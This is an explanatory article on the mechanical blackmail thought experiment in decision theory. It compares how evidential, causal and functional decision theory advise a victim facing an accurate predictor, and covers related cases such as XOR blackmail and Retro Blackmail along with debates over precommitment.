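# Mechanical blackmail: should a predictable agent pay a blackmail device?

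## What is the blackmail device, and when does the blackmailer use it?

Mechanical blackmail is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and preferences ought to choose. A blackmailer builds a device that will harm her victim unless the victim pays, and she switches it on only if she predicts that the victim would pay. The victim then learns that the device is running. Paying is a much smaller loss than the harm, but if the blackmailer had expected the victim to refuse, she would not have switched the device on. Followers of the two leading theories of rational choice pay, and followers of a newer rival refuse. They disagree about whether the victim should consider only what can still happen, or also the fact that a disposition to refuse would have prevented the threat.

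Yudkowsky and Soares named the problem and gave it its present form in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to align advanced AI with human interests. The case is the last of nine dilemmas they use to compare their own theory with its rivals.

### The case and its stipulations

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a computer program that, once started, will publish the information on the internet unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she cannot stop the program herself. When the program starts, it automatically sends the victim a letter announcing the threat. The blackmailer wants the $1,000 but does not want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program if and only if she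 predicts that the victim would pay on receiving the letter. She is a perfect predictor of the victim. The victim has now received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

The dollar amounts stand for utility, a measure of how much an agent cares about an outcome. A loss of $1,000,000 is therefore a thousand times as bad as a loss of $1,000, and the figures already include any shame or dislike of risk.

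The blackmailer uses a program because ordinary blackmail with this material would be weak. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, observed that threats are inherently hard to believe because carrying one out usually harms the threatener too. If the victim refused to pay, this blackmailer would have to either back down or ruin herself for nothing, and the victim could reasonably bet that she would back down. Ellsberg listed four remedies, including putting up a forfeit and appearing irrational. The first is for the threatener to bind himself irrevocably, which the blackmailer does by using the program. By the time the victim reads the letter, she can no longer back down or bargain, so the victim will lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000.

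Because publication also costs the blackmailer a million dollars, she has a strong reason not to start the program against someone who would never pay. If publication hurt only the victim, she would lose nothing by threatening such people and might as well threaten everybody.

To leave alone the victims who would not pay, the blackmailer has to predict who they are. An agent who would pay on receiving the letter is a payer, and one who would not is a refuser. The blackmailer predicts which of these the victim is. If Yudkowsky and Soares had written only that she starts the program if and only if the victim will pay, two outcomes would be equally consistent with the victim being a payer: a letter followed by payment, or no letter and no payment. Drawing on similar puzzles, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) argue in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*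 that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's rule for deciding and never directly on the act, because an agent who sees the prediction before acting might otherwise falsify it. Mechanical blackmail already follows this rule, with every payer getting a letter and no refuser getting one.

If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a refuser never receives the letter, which makes the question "should the victim pay?" awkward. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also consider a blackmailer who sometimes errs. Her false-alarm rate is the probability that she wrongly predicts payment and so blackmails a refuser.

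### When the threat is worth making

The blackmailer's caution follows from her own payoffs. Let q be the probability, by her lights, that the victim will pay once the program is running. She gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if not, so her expected gain from starting the program is

1,000 × q − 1,000,000 × (1 − q).

This is positive only when q is greater than 1,000,000 / 1,001,000, or about 99.9%, because one refusal costs the blackmailer as much as a thousand payments bring in. If she is 99% sure the victim will pay, she loses $9,010 on average. If she is 99.95% sure, she makes about $500.

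How accurately the blackmailer must predict depends on what share of her possible victims would pay. Suppose she examines 1,000 people, half of them payers, and recognises every payer. The payers bring in $500,000, half the cost of one publication, so she profits only if she expects fewer than 0.5 false alarms among the 500 refusers, a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. If only 100 of the 1,000 are payers, they bring in $100,000, and she must expect fewer than 0.1 false alarms among the 900 refusers, a rate below roughly 0.011%. Refusers make blackmail harder to profit from even when she never means to threaten them, because each is another person she might threaten by mistake, which would be very expensive.

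The threat is worth making if q, the probability of payment, exceeds L / (L + D), where D is the sum the blackmailer demands and L is her own loss from publication. If L is zero, any chance of payment justifies the threat. If L and D are equal, she needs better than even odds. With the 2017 figures, q must be close to 1, but an earlier version of the problem used quite different figures.

### The AI trader and the virus

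Yudkowsky and Soares took the problem from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), though they cite the 2015 edition. MIRI announced the original on 16 December 2014 as one of six reports setting out its research agenda (*New report*, 2014). The report is about how an artificial agent should make decisions, so the victim in its blackmail case is a machine.

In this version, which Soares and Fallenstein call the Counterfactual Blackmail problem, an AI agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher, known for honesty and for skill at predicting AI systems, obtains the agent's source code and can then predict it perfectly. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both sides at least $150 million. The virus lies dormant for a day after release, and the agent can stop it from activating only by wiring the researcher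 $100 million within those 24 hours. The researcher sends the agent a message that proves the virus is in place and demands the money.

The two versions have the same structure but different break-even points. A researcher who gains $100 million from payment and loses $150 million from refusal comes out ahead on average whenever payment is more than 60% likely (somewhat more if the losses exceed the stated minimum). Someone indifferent to risk might therefore gamble on a doubtful victim. Soares and Fallenstein rule this out by making the researcher "very risk averse", willing to release the virus only when quite sure of payment. In the 2017 version, the amounts alone largely ensure the same caution. The victim is also under much more pressure to pay, because it can avoid the damage for a thousandth of its cost, whereas the trading agent had to hand over two-thirds of what it stood to lose.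 Another variant in the 2014 report, Retro Blackmail, lets the agent rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

Source code makes the prediction easy to picture, but the puzzle also arises without it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) discussed two people on a desert island who cannot hide anything from each other. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb in order to enslave the other. Parfit's threatener relies on a settled disposition to carry out threats, whereas the later cases use a virus or a program.

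### Three ways to calculate expected utility

The theories that disagree about the blackmail letter all tell an agent to maximise expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if the agent performs the act, then adds up the results. The phrase "if the agent performs the act" is difficult to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes ordinary conditional probability as a handy reading of it, and one of the three theories adopts this reading.

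Evidential decision theory (EDT) is that theory. Write U for utility, a for an act and x for whatever the agent has observed. EDT recommends the act with the highest

E[U | a, x],

the utility the agent should expect on learning that it had performed a. MacDermott and colleagues sum it up as choosing the act with the best news value.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Its formula is

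E[U | do(a), x].

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. The agent imagines someone setting the act to a from outside, lets the act's causal effects change to match, and holds everything else fixed.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) illustrates the difference with a standard example, an imaginary genetic lesion that both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer. Smokers therefore get cancer more often than non-smokers, even if smoking is harmless. Conditioning compares people who smoke with people who don't, so it picks up the effect of the lesion. Intervening compares a world in which everyone smokes with one in which nobody does, and the lesion is equally common in both. An agent following EDT may therefore give up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, while an agent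 following CDT will smoke.

Functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, keeps the intervention and moves it. Its follower chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure, wherever that procedure is run or accurately predicted. If we leave out the agent's model of the world, which the published formula lists as a further input, FDT recommends the act with the highest

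E[U | do(FDT(x) = a)].

Here FDT(x) is the procedure's output for the observation x. Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe the idea in much the same terms in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, while a CDT agent asks which physical action would.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares use two calculators to explain what it means to change a procedure's output "wherever it is predicted" when the prediction lies in the past. The calculators are on opposite sides of the globe, and both are working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. Neither calculator affects the other, and their designs may differ, but they agree because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive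 dependence. Each machine's behaviour depends on the function, so if the function had a different value, both displays would show a different number.

An FDT agent ignores coincidental correlations. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, painting the first green would not change the color of the second. The agent does take ordinary causation into account, as a special case. For example, a clerk who copies down the Paris calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

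On this view, a good predictor is like a second calculator. She has a model of the agent, which may be a simulation or just a set of notes. When the model is accurate, her prediction and the agent's later act both depend on the same function. She can make mistakes, just as a calculator can malfunction, but errors only weaken the connection.

Newcomb's problem, the best-known case involving a predictor, illustrates all three formulas. An agent may take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. CDT treats the contents as fixed, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. FDT gives the same two figures as EDT,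 because the prediction and the choice are outputs of one function. In the smoking case, FDT gives the same answer as CDT, because a lesion computes nothing. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of argument over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus, and defends CDT.

Statisticians have methods for discovering what causes what, but nobody has a comparable method for discovering what depends subjunctively on what, so FDT has a gap that its rivals do not. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and MacDermott and colleagues note that no one can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know. This problem doesn't arise in the blackmail case, which stipulates that the blackmailer perfectly predicts the agent's decision.

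### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

The formulas also treat the observation, x, differently, which matters a great deal to a victim who has already received the letter. EDT and CDT both condition on x, so the agent takes what it has seen as settled, updates its beliefs and picks the best act from there. In FDT's formula, x appears only inside the brackets, as an input to the procedure. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the theory, explains the name by saying that an agent implements a function from its goals and its history of observations to its actions.

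A policy is a rule that states what to do for each possible observation, such as "pay if the letter comes, otherwise do nothing" or "do nothing either way." Soares and Fallenstein recommend choosing a policy using the probabilities the agent held before observing anything, then following it. Theories that work this way are called updateless. Usually the best policy is to do whatever looks best given each observation, so this method gives the same answer as choosing an action after observing. The answers can differ when somebody else has acted on a prediction of the policy.

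MacDermott and colleagues treat whether an agent updates on its observations as a separate question from whether it reasons with evidence, causes or functions, which gives them six theories, including an updateless CDT. Plain EDT and CDT update on observations, and FDT does not. The 2017 FDT formula selects a single act for a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer the agent to select a whole policy, but that the distinction makes no difference in the dilemmas they discuss. Either way, the FDT agent compares what would happen if its procedure returned "pay" when given the letter with what would happen if it returned "refuse", including whether a letter would be sent at all.

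## What do the three decision theories tell the victim to do?

A victim who follows CDT treats the letter as a settled fact. The program is running, and all the victim can still influence is whether it publishes. Wiring the money stops it, so

E[U | do(pay), letter] = −1,000

E[U | do(refuse), letter] = −1,000,000,

and paying is better by $999,000. EDT uses a plain conditional in place of the "do" but arrives at the same two figures, because the letter and the victim's response together determine the loss. A follower of EDT therefore pays too.

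EDT and CDT agree here, though they disagree about Newcomb's problem, because the blackmail letter reveals the prediction. In Newcomb's problem the agent hasn't seen the prediction, so taking one box is good news about it. Once the victim has read the letter, refusing can no longer be good news about the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares show the same effect in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. An agent who can see the million takes both boxes under both theories, because the million is there either way.

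These calculations don't depend on the blackmailer's accuracy, so followers of CDT and EDT would pay even if she had picked them at random. A blackmailer who knows that her victim follows either theory can predict that the victim will pay and start the program safely.

### How FDT arrives at refusal

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a graph of the problem as an FDT agent would model it. One node represents the output of the agent's decision procedure when it receives the letter, and another represents the output when it receives no letter. The blackmailer's prediction depends on the first node. Her decision whether to send the letter then determines which output controls the agent's action.

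When the agent receives the letter, it intervenes on the letter node. If no letter had come, it would have intervened on the no-letter node. The letter therefore affects which output the agent sets, but the agent does not use it to rule out the branch of the model in which the blackmailer sent no letter.

Suppose the agent sets the letter node to "pay". The blackmailer predicts payment and starts the program, the letter arrives, and the agent loses $1,000. Now suppose it sets the node to "refuse". The blackmailer predicts refusal and leaves the program alone. No letter arrives, and the agent loses nothing. With a perfect predictor,

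E[U | do(FDT(letter) = pay)] = −1,000

E[U | do(FDT(letter) = refuse)] = 0,

so the agent refuses.

The scenario that makes refusing look good under FDT contains no refusal. Schwarz noticed this when he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he objects that they often write as if FDT considered what would happen if the agent performed the act. In English, "if the victim refused, the victim would refuse" is trivially true, yet FDT evaluates refusal here by looking only at scenarios without one. Schwarz recommended that they speak only of what the procedure returns. FDT's formula already has this form, and it makes sense because a function can have a value for an input it never receives, just as 6288 + 1048 has an answer even if nobody types it into a calculator.

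FDT tells the victim not to pay the blackmailer, but it recommends paying in some other problems. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Followers of CDT and EDT, who pay the blackmailer, would gain nothing by paying the driver once they were in the city. They know this in advance and can't honestly promise to pay, so she leaves them behind. A follower of FDT pays, because agents whose decision procedure returns "pay" in the city usually get the lift.

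### A blackmailer who is never wrong

A perfect predictor sends the letter only to payers, so the probability of receiving the letter and refusing is zero. The usual definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, which leaves E[U | refuse, letter] undefined here. EDT therefore cannot simply assign refusal a loss of $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by having EDT ignore any act of probability zero. The victim then pays because paying is the only act left to consider, and the threatened damage plays no part in the decision. Schwarz objects that many writers, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, have denied that a conditional value must be undefined when the condition has probability zero. Even if the value were undefined, he sees no reason to rank it below every number.

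Soares and Fallenstein consider making the agent slightly uncertain about its own behaviour, so that every act has nonzero probability, but find this unsatisfactory. It also wouldn't help here, because a letter followed by a refusal still has probability zero if the blackmailer foresees even the agent's lapses. Refusal has an ordinary conditional value only if the blackmailer can make mistakes.

CDT can assign a value to refusing without this change, because an intervention can set the agent's act to one it was certain not to perform. The agent imagines refusing while the letter and the program stay as they are, and so imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, though they concede that an FDT agent also imagines something impossible when, having received the letter, it pictures a world in which the letter never came.

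A reader of Schwarz's post argued that a refuser facing a perfect predictor cannot suffer the loss that critics of FDT describe, because anyone who receives the letter can be certain that they are not a refuser. Schwarz replied that he had always meant a blackmailer who is extremely reliable but fallible. Some refusers do receive the letter from such a blackmailer.

### A blackmailer who sometimes errs

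Suppose the blackmailer recognises every payer but has a false-alarm rate of f. EDT can now give refusal its value of −$1,000,000 in the ordinary way, and followers of CDT and EDT pay as before. For a follower of FDT, the comparison becomes

E[U | do(FDT(letter) = pay)] = −1,000

E[U | do(FDT(letter) = refuse)] = −1,000,000 × f.

Refusing is better when f is below 0.1%, the sum demanded divided by the damage threatened.

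Yudkowsky and Soares work through an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusal costs $900 on average and FDT recommends refusing. They then write that the agent pays if the error rate is 0.011%. This appears to be a slip, because that rate would lower the expected cost of refusing to $110 and make refusal even more attractive. They probably meant 0.11%, which gives $1,100.

If 10,000 refusers face a blackmailer with a false-alarm rate of 0.09%, on average nine of them receive the letter and lose $9 million between them. If all 10,000 were payers, they would lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. Refusers as a group therefore lose $1 million less. Yet each of the nine could have saved $999,000 by paying, and critics of FDT think they should have.

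A victim who tries to spare the nine by refusing in general but paying when the letter is a mistake loses the advantage of refusing. A refuser who receives the letter can infer that the blackmailer has made a mistake, so someone with this policy would pay whenever the letter came. That makes them a payer, and the blackmailer, who recognises every payer, would send them the letter.

The threshold changes if the blackmailer also overlooks some payers. Let m be the share of payers she blackmails. A payer then loses $1,000 × m on average, and refusing is better only if f is less than a thousandth of m. If she blackmails half the payers, f must be below 0.05% for FDT to recommend refusal. If she chooses victims at random, f and m are equal, and a follower of FDT pays like everyone else, since refusing no longer deters her.

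FDT sometimes recommends paying a blackmailer who can make a profit. When half of her possible victims are payers, her break-even rate is also 0.1%, so FDT recommends refusal whenever she can profit. But if nine in ten are payers, she can profit at any rate below 0.9%. At 0.5%, for example, she makes money while a refuser loses $5,000 on average, so a follower of FDT would pay this less accurate blackmailer.

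In Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version, the demand was two-thirds of the damage. If the researcher recognised every payer, refusing would therefore be the better policy at any false-alarm rate below two-thirds (the threshold would be somewhat lower if the damage exceeded the stated minimum). A policy of refusal is easier to justify when the demand is large compared with the damage. With the 2017 figures, it is justified only against a very accurate blackmailer.

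### The termite letter

CDT and EDT agree about mechanical blackmail but disagree about a similar problem called XOR blackmail. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of two statements is true.) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The letter explains all this, and she must decide whether to pay.

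| | Mechanical blackmail | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pay | Pay |
| CDT | Pay | Refuse |
| FDT | Refuse | Refuse |
| What a policy of refusing changes | Whether the blackmailer makes the threat | When the letter comes, but not whether there are termites |

Once the letter has arrived, paying shows that the house is free of termites, and refusing shows that it is infested. EDT therefore compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, the same figures as in mechanical blackmail, and recommends paying. Even with a perfect predictor, the calculation involves no division by zero here, because refusers with termites do receive the letter.

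CDT tells the victim to pay the blackmailer, because wiring the money stops the program. It tells the homeowner not to pay the predictor, because paying has no effect on the termites and leaves the homeowner $1,000 worse off, whatever the probability of an infestation.

FDT also recommends refusal, but by a different route. Let p be the probability of termites before any letter comes. A payer loses $1,000,000 if there are termites and $1,000 if there are not, since that is when the letter reaches her. A refuser loses $1,000,000 if there are termites and nothing otherwise. The expected losses are

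payer: 1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p)

refuser: 1,000,000 × p.

The chance of termites is the same in both lines, so a policy of paying only adds the cost of the payment. But in mechanical blackmail, the policy also affects the chance of being threatened, because the program threatens a refuser only when the blackmailer makes a mistake.

MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), in which Soares answers an anonymous commenter, makes this easier to see by listing four worlds, one for each combination of letter or no letter and termites or no termites. If the homeowner would refuse to pay, the only possible worlds are the one with both a letter and termites and the one with neither. If she would pay, the only possible worlds are the one with a letter but no termites and the one with termites but no letter. Her decision determines which pair is possible, but each pair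 contains one world with termites, and her decision doesn't make that world less likely. As Levinstein and Soares put it, paying merely changes when the letter is sent.

Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose a refuser receives the letter and therefore has termites. According to CDT, if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, so the predictor would have been wrong. According to FDT, the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, but she would still have had termites.

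XOR blackmail began as Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem, which again concerns an AI agent that trades on the stock market. The agent has invested in a company whose head is the subject of rumours. It puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4%, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows the truth applies the same either-or rule and asks for $100 million. An agent that would pay expects to lose $100.2 million, almost all of it to the researcher, while one that would refuse expects to lose $600,000.

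Yudkowsky dislikes the name XOR blackmail. In *Termite dilemma*, an entry on the wiki of the forum LessWrong, he points out that the scenario isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything. The letter is even useful to a homeowner who follows CDT or FDT, as a free and reliable warning of an infestation.

### Can EDT escape paying for good news?

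Defenders of EDT often answer apparent counterexamples with the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. In the smoking case, an agent who notices its own craving already has the evidence that smoking would provide, so it may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this defence doesn't work for the termite letter, because the link between paying and having no termites comes from the letter being true, and self-knowledge doesn't remove that link. Even a homeowner who is sure that she will pay still regards refusing as terrible news.

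A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* offered a different defence of EDT. Blackmail is a kind of attack, the reader argued, and attackers could just as well target followers of CDT or any other theory, so losing to one proves little. This is unconvincing for XOR blackmail, because the predictor profits from people who would pay, whatever theory they follow, and a follower of EDT could avoid the loss by being someone who refuses.

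Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think XOR blackmail supports the old charge that EDT recommends burying one's head in the sand, but they prefer a case without an unusual predictor. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture a prisoner if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, the prisoner sees a light that is usually red if the coin landed tails and green if it landed heads. Each time he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it always shows red in any later round. The captors erase his memory after each round. He is sure he will make the same choice whenever he sees red, so if he pays now, he may already have rigged the light, which makes red weaker evidence of tails. In one version, the probability of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 87% if he does. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying can't change how the coin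 landed.

Isaacs and Levinstein also report a reply from Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT. Ahmed would apply the ostrich label only to theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT doesn't recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but still hold that paying in their case is a mistake.

*Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017) suggests a more promising answer. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, an agent reading the message can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. Suppose the researcher runs the simulation whether or not there is a scandal. The simulated agent then reads the message in every case, so reading it no longer proves that exactly one of the two conditions holds.

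Suppose the agent cares only about real losses and weights each possible occasion of reading the message, real or simulated, by the chance that it occurs. With the 0.4% chance of a scandal, an agent following EDT now expects to lose about $1.2 million if it refuses and about $100.1 million if it pays, so it refuses. But the answer depends on the figures. A homeowner who reasons the same way about a 1% chance of termites expects to lose about $19,800 if she refuses and $6,000 if she pays, so she still pays.

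Choosing a policy in advance solves the problem more reliably. Before any letter arrives, payers and refusers are equally likely to have termites, so being a payer is not evidence against having them. An updateless follower of EDT therefore refuses to pay when the termite letter arrives. It also refuses in mechanical blackmail if the blackmailer recognises every payer and has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

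## Would precommitment solve the problem?

Followers of CDT and EDT pay once they have read the letter. Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, though, both would want to bind themselves to refuse, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they would pay for the chance to do so. If blackmail is otherwise certain, a binding contract to refuse is worth up to $1,000 to them, because the blackmailer would predict the refusal and not run the program. If the chance of meeting such a blackmailer is one in ten, the contract is worth up to $100.

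The contract is worth less if the blackmailer makes mistakes. At a false-alarm rate of 0.09%, a bound victim still expects to lose $900, so the contract is worth only $100. At rates above 0.1%, followers of CDT and EDT would turn it down even if it were free.

The contract also has to be as irrevocable as the blackmailer's program. A bound victim who receives the letter by mistake would pay up to $999,000 to be released from the contract. If the lawyer holding it would cancel it for $50,000, the victim would buy the release and then pay the blackmailer. The blackmailer would foresee this and treat the victim as someone who pays.

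### Commitment without a contract

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents don't need a contract because they "always act as they would have precommitted to act". Such an agent also wouldn't want to switch temporarily to CDT after receiving the blackmail letter, because it would then pay.

People usually have to restrict their own options or stake their livelihood to make a binding commitment. An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) gets the same benefit without doing either when it faces an accurate predictor, because it considers its decision process as public as a promise. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this "costless commitment".

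This works only if the predictor can read the agent's decision process. Suppose the blackmailer is a poor judge of character, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but can recognize a binding contract, which lowers the rate to 0.01%. Without a contract, a follower of FDT pays the blackmailer and loses $1,000. A contract reduces the expected loss to $100, so the agent would pay up to $900 for it.

An agent can act as it would have precommitted to act without adopting all of FDT. MacDermott and colleagues show that an ordinary theory needs two changes. The agent must choose a decision rule instead of a single act, and it must stop conditioning on what it has observed. A CDT agent that makes both changes follows updateless CDT and refuses to pay the blackmailer. But Soares and Fallenstein found a version of the problem in which even this agent pays.

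### Retro Blackmail

Retro Blackmail has the same AI agent, $100 million demand and $150 million virus as Soares and Fallenstein's original case, but changes the timing. The researcher first obtains a copy of the agent's original source code. The agent knows this and can now rewrite itself to refuse to pay. The researcher then decides whether to release the virus by working out what an agent with the original code would do, including whether it would rewrite itself.

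An agent following CDT reasons as follows:

1. The researcher's decision depends on the copy. Nothing the agent does now can affect the copy, so the agent treats the copy's behaviour as fixed.
2. If the copy would rewrite itself, the researcher expects refusal and doesn't release the virus. The agent is safe whether or not it rewrites itself too.
3. If the copy would not rewrite itself, the researcher releases the virus. An agent that has rewritten itself then refuses and loses $150 million, while one that hasn't pays $100 million.
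4. Rewriting therefore never helps and may cost $50 million, so the agent leaves its code alone.

The copy reasons the same way, so the researcher predicts payment, releases the virus and collects the money. An agent that is sure the copy would not rewrite itself should even be willing to pay to avoid rewriting itself. Soares and Fallenstein put the amount at $49 million, just under the $50 million difference in step 3. The agent's belief about the copy is also correct, since neither rewrites itself.

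A follower of FDT rejects step 1. The agent and the copy run the same procedure, so if one rewrites itself, the other does too. The agent therefore compares losing nothing with losing $100 million, and rewrites itself.

CDT does recommend that an agent rewrite itself to refuse blackmail from anyone who copies its code in the future, because the rewrite will cause those people to predict refusal. The rewritten agent will still pay blackmailers who copied its code before the change. Soares and Fallenstein use this to answer the suggestion that programmers could leave an AI system to repair its own decision theory. A system that starts with CDT would never repair this weakness, so anyone with its original code could exploit it.

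### Does EDT rewrite itself?

Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable "for similar reasons", but they don't work through the case. The argument used for CDT doesn't carry over, because it depends on treating the copy's behaviour as fixed. An agent that follows EDT would see rewriting itself as evidence that the copy would do so too, and therefore as good news about the virus.

Let r be the probability that the copy does whatever the agent does. An agent that rewrites itself loses $150 million if the copy doesn't match it, while one that leaves its code alone loses $100 million if the copy does match it. The expected losses, in millions of dollars, are

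rewrite: 150 × (1 − r)

leave alone: 100 × r.

Rewriting is better if r is above 60%. The copy has the same code as the agent, so r should normally be much higher than that, and EDT recommends the change.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, reached a similar result for Newcomb's problem. If the predictor makes the prediction before the agent is born, a follower of CDT sees no point in binding herself to take one box, and ends up with $1,000. A follower of EDT does bind herself, even when the boxes are transparent, if she can do so before seeing what they contain.

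Precommitment doesn't always solve the problem for EDT. Meacham considers an agent who knows from the start of her life what the boxes contain. Binding herself can't give her favorable evidence about the contents, so she takes both boxes. Likewise, an EDT agent that knew about the virus from the start of its existence would pay. An agent that has already worked out that the original code doesn't rewrite itself may also see its own rewriting as a sign of a hardware fault, which would be no evidence about the copy. In every version, an EDT agent needs a chance to rewrite itself before the virus arrives, whereas an FDT agent can refuse when the time comes.

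### Is the missing contract an excuse?

If CDT and EDT do badly only when nobody offers a contract, perhaps the theories aren't to blame. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory this way in 2004. In one of their cases, Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, one after another, and she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Each slice is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and is expelled. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred slices, she would eat most of the apple and stay. They think this shows only that being able to bind oneself is useful.

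Meacham thinks this addresses a different problem, one in which the agent is offered a contract. Showing that she would do well in that problem doesn't defend how she does in this one. Omniscience would help her too, but we can't excuse a theory's bad advice by pointing out that agents aren't omniscient. The excuse is even weaker in Retro Blackmail, where CDT recommends turning the contract down.

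Meacham describes a theory that can do better without a contract, which weakens the excuse. An agent following his "cohesive decision theory" finds the strategy with the highest expected utility by her initial beliefs and preferences, then follows it in her present situation. In effect, she does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, without needing willpower or an earlier plan. The theory's causal and evidential versions should disagree about Retro Blackmail for the same reason that CDT and EDT do.

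Meacham admits that the theory also has odd results. An alcoholic who likes the company at the local bar expects that she will drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory implies that she should go. A victim who expects to panic and pay when the letter comes is in a similar position, so a contract would protect her but advice to refuse won't.

### Gauthier on promises and threats

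The philosopher David Gauthier had already argued that a rational agent can sometimes do without a contract. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he discusses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a rich scholar will give you $1 million if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money, but you can't intend to drink it if you know you will change your mind. Gauthier observes that you would spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth if that would get you the million. He argues that it would surely be better to make up your mind to drink the toxin, drink it, and avoid the uncomfortable night.

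Soares and Fallenstein name Gauthier as a forerunner of choosing by policy, but his 1994 view gives less support for refusing blackmail than this suggests, because it treats promises and threats differently. Gauthier had earlier held that if it was rational to make a threat, it was rational to carry it out. In 1994 he gave this up, and held that keeping a commitment is rational only if it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Keeping a promise that won you somebody's help usually meets this condition, but carrying out a failed threat does not, because it leaves you worse off than if you had made no threat.

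A refuser who receives the letter by mistake is in much the same position as someone whose threat has failed. Refusing costs $1,000,000, whereas an agent with no commitment would have lost $1,000, so refusal fails the test Gauthier adopted after abandoning a view closer to FDT. He allows an agent to count the benefits of a whole policy, so someone who saved over $1,000,000 by deterring more than a thousand such blackmailers over a lifetime could rationally accept one publication. But he rules out "apocalyptic" threats, which would cost more to carry out than the whole policy could gain. Refusing is apocalyptic in this sense for a victim who meets only one blackmailer.

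Gauthier suggests that the rational response to threats may be a policy of resisting them, but he doesn't develop the idea. Parfit (2001) rejected even Gauthier's account of promises, arguing that a disposition can be worth acquiring and still be irrational to act on.

Under a proposal from July 2026, a person should refuse to pay even though refusing may be irrational. Decision theory still determines which choices are rational, while a separate "commitment theory" studies what it would have been good to precommit to. The person makes one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever commitment theory turns out to require. If the blackmail letter comes, she refuses out of loyalty to her past self, much as people get up early because they told themselves to the night before.

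This avoids any claim that the victim can influence a past prediction, but the date of the commitment then matters, as it does in Retro Blackmail. According to the proposal, nobody can exploit this dependence on timing because nobody has studied human beings closely enough before they commit themselves. That is plausible for people, but less so for a program whose original code someone may have kept.

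### What if the blackmailer commits first?

Refusing doesn't deter a blackmailer who threatens everyone, so a follower of FDT pays her. She would need a special reason to make such threats, because a few refusers could wipe out her profit. But if she could bind herself to threaten everyone, and the victims knew it before settling on a policy, they would all do better as payers. The possible outcomes for each victim are these:

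| | She threatens only predicted payers | She threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Victim is a payer | Victim loses $1,000, she gains $1,000 | Victim loses $1,000, she gains $1,000 |
| Victim is a refuser | Neither loses anything | Each loses $1,000,000 |

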